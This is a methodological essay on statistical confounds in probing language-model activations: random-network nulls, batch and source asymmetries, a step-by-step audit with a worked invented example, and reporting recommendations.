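In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness. It cites earlier work in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods all returned plausible results on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the paper argues that beating chance is not enough and that a finding should also beat what the same method returns on randomized networks.

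The proposed test runs the full analysis on B randomized networks and computes

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 randomized networks and 0.0099 with 100. The paper applies the test with 100 randomized networks to three probing tasks on small models.

| Task and model | Against a simple baseline | Against randomized networks |
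|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers do better |
| Coordinates of named places, Pythia-160M | Large effects, even for the input embeddings | The final layers do better |

Randomized networks do well because random weights transform the information about which words occur without removing it. The average activation still depends on those words, and a probe can learn that some of them are common in bad reviews. Sentiment is therefore readable from BERT's activations, but the probe result doesn't support the claim that BERT learned to represent it. In the third task, the randomized networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Only the improvement over that baseline can be attributed to the later layers.

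The same comparison with a random network would expose some pipeline asymmetries but could miss others. If only the unsafe prompts contained an extra formatting marker, a random network would probably separate the classes too. But the very large activation at the first token may not appear in a random network, so averaging could produce a length effect only in the trained one. A trained network may also represent the source dataset more clearly than a random one does, and would then pass the test for the wrong reason.

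The paper responds to the objection that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. It argues that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. It also argues that judging methods only by their usefulness doesn't avoid the problem, because a usefulness benchmark without a null can mislead in the same way. It exempts exploratory work that only aims to generate hypotheses.

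It also concedes that a null does not solve what it considers the deeper problem, which is that several explanations can fit equally well. In its example, two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Switching off one component does not change the output, so either one alone passes a standard test as the full explanation.

A method that gives the same result for a trained and a random network can't support a claim about training, so there is a strong case for using a random network as a null. But three illustrative tasks on small models are not enough to estimate how many published findings would fail that comparison.

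### Asymmetries in careful studies

Minor asymmetries seem to be routine, even in studies designed to catch confounds. Readers can see one in Lu's study only because Lu reported the batch sizes. Lu ran the smaller models in batches of four for the main data and two for the additional test data, then used directions fitted at one batch size to score activations computed at the other.

The mismatch was very probably harmless. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that changing batch size and format flipped very few verdicts at the prompt and moved AUROC by at most 0.0005. Lu's main measure is the difference between two AUROCs, one for how well the self-judgement direction tracks self-judgement and one for how well the correctness direction tracks correctness. If the same limit applied to each, rounding could change that difference by up to about 0.001. The smallest of the 16 differences on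 the additional test data was 0.091.

Lu's largest model ran in batches of two throughout, and its differences ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, so the pattern does not depend on the mismatch. A small doubt remains because Khatri did not test batches of two or the type of processor that Lu used.

The answer letter was a more ordinary confound in Lu's study, and it mattered more. The additional tests used multiple-choice questions, so Lu took the activation from an answer letter. After Lu adjusted for the letter and its probability, 15 of the 16 differences remained clearly positive, but one fell from 0.193 to −0.030.

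The stress test by Gupta and colleagues contains an asymmetry too. The instruction probe had been trained without the last five tokens of each statement, but the team tested it on the average of the whole response. The false ending could therefore influence the score, which may have added to that probe's false positives. Khatri's own comparisons of number formats also varied the processor type along with the format for two of the three models. Three examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that an asymmetry alone is a poor sign of a false finding.

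### Which asymmetries have the strongest evidence against them

This ranking is based on how strongly the evidence links each kind of asymmetry to false findings, not on how much harm each could do in a particular study.

| Rank | Asymmetry | Strongest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditions come from different source datasets | Wang and colleagues: probes flagged 63–92% of harmless rewrites | How many published probes rely on such data |
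| 2 | Prompt format or instructions differ with the label | Devbunova: a probe classified 94.5% of reformatted user requests as tests; von Klinski and colleagues: all eight probes failed a test | Results on prompts from many independent sources |
| 3 | Tokens differ in what they contain or where the researcher measures | The forum experiment, where a template's effect reversed with the pooling rule; Noël's withdrawn conclusion about autoencoder features | Replications on more models |
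| 4 | Padding, start tokens or tokenization differ | Himelstein and colleagues: exposed padding changed activations in several models | A published finding traced to such an error |
| 5 | Stored files or library settings differ | Documentation of changes to weights and layer numbering | Any measurement of the effect on conclusions |
| 6 | Batch size or number format differs | Khatri: very few changed verdicts when both classes had the same settings | A test in which the setting differs with the label |

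The first two places in the ranking are secure, because researchers changed the suspected cause and the probe's outputs changed with it. The order of the last three is much less certain. The sixth kind ranks last because researchers measured its effects and found them small, whereas the fourth and fifth have hardly been studied as causes of false findings. The ranking may also reflect how easy each kind is to notice. A reader can tell from a paper that its two classes came from different datasets, but a missing attention mask or a centred activation file shows up only in the code, which may not be public.

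## How to audit an activation pipeline

An audit has to cover the whole pipeline, because a difference that is harmless in one study can coincide with the label in the next. The steps below follow the order of the work, and the early ones matter most because no later check can separate two effects that the design has merged. Researchers have tried some of these steps on language models, but others come from genomics or medicine and appear to be untested on activations.

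### Before extraction

The researcher first lists every technical factor that could differ between prompts, such as source dataset, template, length, run, batch size, number format, processor and software version. For each factor, the researcher then counts how many prompts from each condition have each value and puts the counts in a table. If every value occurs with only one condition, the factor and the condition are completely confounded.

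Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, describe the kind of error such a table can prevent. They trained a neural network to recognize 16 genetic changes from scans of mouse skulls, and it was 85% accurate. Its mistakes looked biologically sensible because it often confused related genes. But the scans for each genetic change came from only one of eight studies, and 18 of the 20 mistakes stayed within the same study and mouse strain, compared with about two expected by chance. The table cannot show factors that nobody recorded. The skull collection lists study, strain and sex, but not the scanner or the scanning session.

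Next, the researcher spreads the conditions evenly over runs and compute batches, in random order. With two conditions and compute batches of eight, each batch gets four prompts from each condition. If two prompts are versions of the same text, they go in the same batch. This interleaving protects the comparison even from unrecorded changes, such as a software update between two runs. It doesn't help with differences between the prompts themselves, such as length or style.

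Randomization alone can leave a small study unbalanced. If a researcher randomly divides 20 safe and 20 unsafe prompts between two runs of 20, one run will get at least 12 of the unsafe prompts about a third of the time. In *OSAT*, Yan, Ma and colleagues (2012) describe a fully random layout of 576 samples that left all three variables of interest significantly associated with the batch. Mulvey and Lundby (2026), in *Covariate balanced allocation of samples to batches*, therefore recommend searching for a balanced layout. Their software swaps samples between batches and scores the balance from 0 to 1. For one study of 200 heart biopsies, the researchers' manual layout scored 0.512 and the software's scored 0.997. Both tools come from genomics, but balance depends only on the layout, so they should work equally well for prompts.

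Some extraction scripts sort prompts by length to reduce padding, which undoes the interleaving. If the conditions differ in length, the sorted batches will again contain mostly one condition. Padding every prompt to the same length makes sorting unnecessary.

Each condition should also come from several sources, and ideally each source should supply both conditions. Researchers can then test a probe on sources that were not in its training data. Using several sources doesn't remove a feature that all the sources of one condition share, such as the answer options in benchmarks. Removing such a feature requires a crossed design like Devbunova's, with several sources in each cell.

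### During extraction

The script should save the extraction configuration with every row, because settings can change within a run, for example when a script reduces the batch size after running out of memory. Later checks depend on this record. For *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri did not save the tokens the models generated and had to reconstruct them from stored output scores.

The next check compares token IDs. For a few prompts from each condition, the researcher looks at the first and last tokens, counts the start tokens, and confirms that the number of ones in the attention mask matches the number of real tokens. This finds doubled start tokens, template differences and added spaces that are invisible in printed text. It can't find errors that occur after tokenization, such as a script that never passes the mask to the model or reads the wrong layer.

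Running some prompts both alone and in a mixed compute batch tests the masking. The sample should include the shortest prompts, which receive the most padding. The two activations will differ slightly because of rounding, so the check needs a tolerance for each number format. Reasonable starting limits for the relative change are 0.001% in fp32, 1% in fp16 and 10% in bf16, which are at least five times the typical changes Khatri measured when only the batch size varied.

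The bf16 limit has some direct support. At an early layer, rounding moved Khatri's prompt activations by at most about 3%, while activations from runs that had diverged to different tokens typically differed by around 100%. A threshold of 10% identified diverged texts almost as well as comparing the tokens did. The other two limits are a matter of judgement. All three may need adjusting, because Khatri compared batches of 4, 8 and 16 with constant padding, and a prompt that runs alone has a different shape. The check can miss masking errors small enough to stay below the limit, and it misses any mistake that affects both versions equally, such as a wrong layer number.

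Finally, every run should include the same set of prompts. Because the text is identical, these technical replicates directly measure the offset between runs. In genomics, *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that such replicates can be used to correct batch effects even in a completely confounded design. The study used cell samples from a family of four. All 15 batches included one daughter's sample as the reference, and each batch otherwise contained samples from only one of the other three people, with five batches per person. After correction with ComBat or by subtracting batch means, samples grouped perfectly by person in a balanced design, but no better than chance in the confounded one. Dividing every measurement by the reference value from the same batch worked in both designs.

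For activations, the equivalent is to subtract the replicates' average offset, since dividing gene measurements corresponds to subtracting their logarithms. No one appears to have tested this correction on activations, and the evidence in genomics is mixed. In an earlier simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the ratio method also performed worse under strong confounding. Yu and colleagues attribute this result to the simulation's assumptions.

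The method assumes that the batch affects the reference and the other samples in the same way. A padding error breaks this assumption because it affects short prompts more, so the fixed set should cover both conditions and the full range of lengths. Replicates also can't reveal differences between source datasets, because each replicate has the same source in every run. Yu and colleagues recommend two or three replicates per batch to limit laboratory costs, but activation studies can use more because running 20 or 50 extra prompts takes very little compute.

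### After extraction

Rerunning the analysis on the same stored file shows whether the analysis code adds variation. Khatri did this and reproduced the accuracy exactly in all 6,336 cases, so the differences the study reported came from the extraction.

The first statistical check is to train a classifier to predict the run or source from the activations. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* reports a closely related test on vectors that neural networks computed from brain scans. The scans came from nine groups, mostly from different sites. With one network's vectors, a linear classifier identified a scan's group 94% of the time but its diagnosis only 67% of the time. Three of the groups came from one site with identical scanners and settings, yet one of these still formed a distinct cluster.

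The researcher should run this check separately within each condition, so that the classifier cannot succeed by recognizing the condition. A nonlinear classifier is also worth trying, particularly after a correction. In the brain study, ComBat reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers to 25–31%, but a nonlinear one still identified the site for 52–64% of scans. If a classifier can predict the batch accurately, a probe could learn the batch effect too, but the main result may still be true because the effect may not be aligned with the label.

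Studies that compare distances between activations need a separate check. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that distances between vectors from tissue images depended more on the source hospital than on whether the tissue was cancerous or normal. Rounding can also affect distances. When Khatri changed only the batch size in bf16, the overlap between each prompt's ten nearest neighbours in the two runs was about 95%.

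The second check is to predict the label without activations. One classifier uses only metadata, such as length, token count and source, and another uses only the words. Schuler and Schuler found that the study a scan came from, together with other recorded details, predicted the genetic change with 72% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the scans. For the simpler task of telling mutants from normal mice, the study alone scored 0.874 and the network 0.872. They recommend comparing a model with this baseline rather than with chance, which is too easy to beat. A high baseline does not prove that the model used the same information.

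Text datasets can be just as predictable. In *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026), details of how the dialogues were constructed predicted their labels almost perfectly. A probe has stronger support if it clearly beats a text baseline. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or a separate model's summary of the text.

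A weak metadata baseline doesn't show that a study is sound, either. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (2026) describes a question-answering test in which metadata alone reached only 64% of the full system's accuracy. But the system was just as accurate when each question came with another question's evidence, so it was not using the evidence, a problem the metadata check would have missed.

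The third check is to apply the probe to the model's input embeddings, before any layer has processed them. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to separate positive from negative adjectives. The probes were 100% accurate on the embeddings, even for adjectives that were not in the training set, so the result showed nothing about what the model computes. Leung then changed the task so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative, and no single word revealed the answer. Accuracy was 50% on the embeddings and rose to 100% by layer 8.

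A probe on the token embeddings finds labels that can be predicted from the words in the prompt. The researcher has to average the embeddings over the whole prompt, because the last token's embedding represents only that token. If every prompt ends with the same template marker, a probe on the last token's embedding will score at chance however different the prompts are. The check misses problems that arise inside the model, such as unmasked padding or rounding.

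The fourth check is a negative control, in which the researcher applies the study's complete analysis to prompts from a single condition, with the run as a pretend label. In the brain study, a classifier separated healthy people at one site from healthy people at another with 100% accuracy. It also reached 100% when all the patients came from one site and all the healthy people from the other. Accuracy for diagnosis within a single site was only 77% at one and 72% at the other. The perfect score in the confounded comparison is therefore not evidence about the disease. The control should cover both conditions, since a fault may affect only one. If each condition has only one run, the control is impossible and only replicates can measure the offset.

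The fifth check is to shuffle the labels within each processing batch, retrain the probe, and repeat this many times. Shuffling within batches preserves the association between batch and label but removes any other link between the label and the activations. The p-value is the share of shuffles for which the probe performs at least as well as it does with the real labels. Chaibub Neto (2018) tested the method on simulated medical data in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*. In one example, the AUROC was 0.98 with the real labels and about 0.9 with shuffled ones, so the classifier had learned something beyond the confounder. In another, the features depended only on the confounder, and the p-value was 0.59 even though the AUROC was 0.75.

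Ordinary shuffling across the whole dataset would have given a baseline of about 0.5, making that 0.75 look like a real finding. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports a score that fell from 0.836 to 0.503 after such shuffling, and warns that this drop does not rule out other confounding. Leung's first experiment also passed an ordinary shuffling test.

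The shuffled results show whether the label adds anything, but not how much the batch contributes. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, prove this for a linear model. Suppose all variables have variance 1, the batch has a direct effect a on the activation, the label has a direct effect b, and batch and label have correlation c. The batch then contributes ac to the association between label and activation, but the average association after shuffling is

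ac + bc²

Shuffling labels within batches can overstate the batch's contribution. Suppose the batch has a standardized direct effect of a = 0.3 on an activation, the label has one of b = 0.5, and batch and label correlate at c = 0.8. The batch then contributes ac = 0.24 of a total association of 0.74, but shuffling gives an estimate of 0.56. The method also misses the effects of unrecorded batches. When batch and label are completely confounded, every label within a batch is the same, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is always 1. No one appears to have tested within-batch shuffling on language-model activations.

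The last check is to hold out whole sources. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing on new batches rather than merging all batches and splitting them at random. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* shows the need for this with two classifiers based on blood platelets, which had performed well within a single centre but reached AUROCs of only 0.55 and 0.54 on 73 new samples.

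If a source supplies all the examples of one label, the researcher can't hold it out but can compare conditions within the sources that contain both. Schuler and Schuler's classifier for distinguishing mutant from normal mice had an AUROC of 0.927 overall, but only 0.729 among studies that supplied both. It misclassified 68% of the normal mice from those studies as mutants, compared with 4% from studies without mutants. Holding out sources doesn't detect shortcuts that all the sources share, or run effects if every source went through the same confounded runs.

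### Deciding whether to correct

The decision depends mainly on whether the conditions overlap within processing batches. If they do, the researcher should leave the activations uncorrected and include the batch in the final analysis. This means fitting a regression with a term for each batch when estimating a difference in average scores, or training and testing within batches and then combining the results when using a probe. If the overlap is so small that the effective sample size is far below the nominal one, the estimate will be imprecise, and collecting more data may be better.

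Some methods, such as clustering, can't include a batch term and need corrected activations. Before correcting them, the researcher should check that there is a batch effect to remove. Oytam and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, applied ComBat to one dataset with a strong batch effect (p = 0.008) and another with little sign of one (p = 0.225). ComBat removed 48% of the variance from the first and 49% from the second, so most of what it removed from the second may have been real signal.

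If the corrected data will be used to train and test a classifier, the researcher should estimate the correction from the training data only. In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) simulated gene-expression data in which the two groups did not really differ. Under complete confounding, cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data for testing) gave an estimated error rate of zero, although the classifiers were wrong about half the time on new data. When they applied ComBat to the whole dataset before splitting it, the estimated error was still too low under partial confounding. It was often far worse than chance under complete confounding, because of the same reversal between training and held-out data that residualization could cause in the reasoning experiment.

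Estimating the correction from the training data prevents this leak, but it does not remove the confounding. In simulated gene data, correction worked better when the groups really differed and the confounding was mild. ComBat then improved the classifiers, and cross-validation gave nearly unbiased estimates of their performance.

After any correction, the researcher should test again whether the batch is predictable. Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried to remove the influence of age from smartphone data about Parkinson's disease. Residualization did not stop the classifier from learning age, but matching patients and healthy participants by age did.

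If the conditions do not overlap within batches, the researcher should collect new data. This is often easy for activations because, unlike a laboratory that has used up its tissue, the researcher can usually rerun the same prompts in an order that mixes the conditions within each batch. Confounding between the condition and the source dataset is harder to fix because the researcher needs new prompts.

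### A worked audit of 400 prompts

In this invented study, a researcher compares 200 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, with 50 of each kind from each of four collections. The researcher scores each activation along a direction fixed in advance. Scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. Unsafe prompts truly score 0.6 higher, but the script for run 2 adds a second start token, which raises scores by an average of 2.4. The researcher doesn't know the size of either effect. Both runs also include the same 20 extra prompts, ten of each kind, as replicates.

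The table shows the results for two designs. For simplicity, the averages contain no random error.

| Design | Run | Safe prompts | Mean score, safe | Unsafe prompts | Mean score, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1 | 200 | 10.0 | 0 | – |
| Confounded | 2 | 0 | – | 200 | 13.0 |
| Interleaved | 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 10.6 |
| Interleaved | 2 | 100 | 12.4 | 100 | 13.0 |

In the confounded design, the unsafe prompts score 3.0 higher, with a standard error of 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.86. The difference is also about 3.0 in each of the four collections, so checking them separately reveals no problem. The cross-tabulation reveals the confound, because the run alone predicts the label perfectly. Neither shuffling within runs nor subtracting each run's average can help.

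The replicates score 2.4 higher in run 2 on average. Their individual offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of the average is 0.11. Subtracting 2.4 from the apparent difference leaves 0.6, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 1.05. About 80% of the apparent difference therefore came from the run.

The remaining 0.6 is less certain than its interval suggests. Suppose the average offset is 2.3 for the ten safe replicates and 2.5 for the ten unsafe ones. Only unsafe prompts went through run 2 in the main data, so 2.5 is the more relevant figure. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, with an interval from about 0 to 1.0, so the data do not establish a difference between safe and unsafe prompts. Comparing token numbers reveals the second start token, and the remedy is to fix the script and rerun all 400 prompts in interleaved order.

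Now suppose the researcher had interleaved the prompts from the beginning but had still overlooked the second start token. Each run contains 100 prompts of each kind, and each collection is also split evenly. The difference is 0.6 within both runs. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.2 and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.0. Shuffling labels within runs gives a p-value of about 0.003. The differences in the four collections are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.4, so they vary no more than expected by chance.

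The audit still detects the fault. Among safe prompts alone, the score distinguishes run 2 from run 1 with an AUROC of 0.80, and the replicates again show an offset of 2.4. The researcher should fix the script, but the fault cannot explain the difference between the conditions because it affected both equally.

The researcher can conclude that unsafe prompts score slightly higher along this direction. The AUROC within runs is only 0.58, so the score would make a poor detector, although the confounded design made it look fairly good. The text baseline and the embedding check address the separate question of whether the difference reflects harmfulness or only vocabulary.

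### What to report

A study of activations should report or release:

- A table of the number of prompts in each condition by source, run and other technical factors. Schuler and Schuler recommend publishing such tables with any pooled dataset.
- The extraction configuration, including software versions, batch size, padding side, how the layers are numbered and which tokens the analysis pools.
- The token numbers for every prompt, or code that reproduces them exactly.
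- The average offset between runs for the replicates, and how much it varies between prompts.
- The results of the metadata, text and embedding baselines, next to the main result.
- Results for each processing batch and each held-out source, with the number of prompts in each condition.
- Any correction, the data used to estimate it, and whether it used the condition labels.
- For a probe that monitors a model, the share of individual verdicts that change between runs, as Khatri recommends.
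- The stored activations, the probe weights, the code with its random seeds and the full set of shuffled results. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes releasing all of these, because the shuffled results allow others to recompute a p-value without repeating the extraction.
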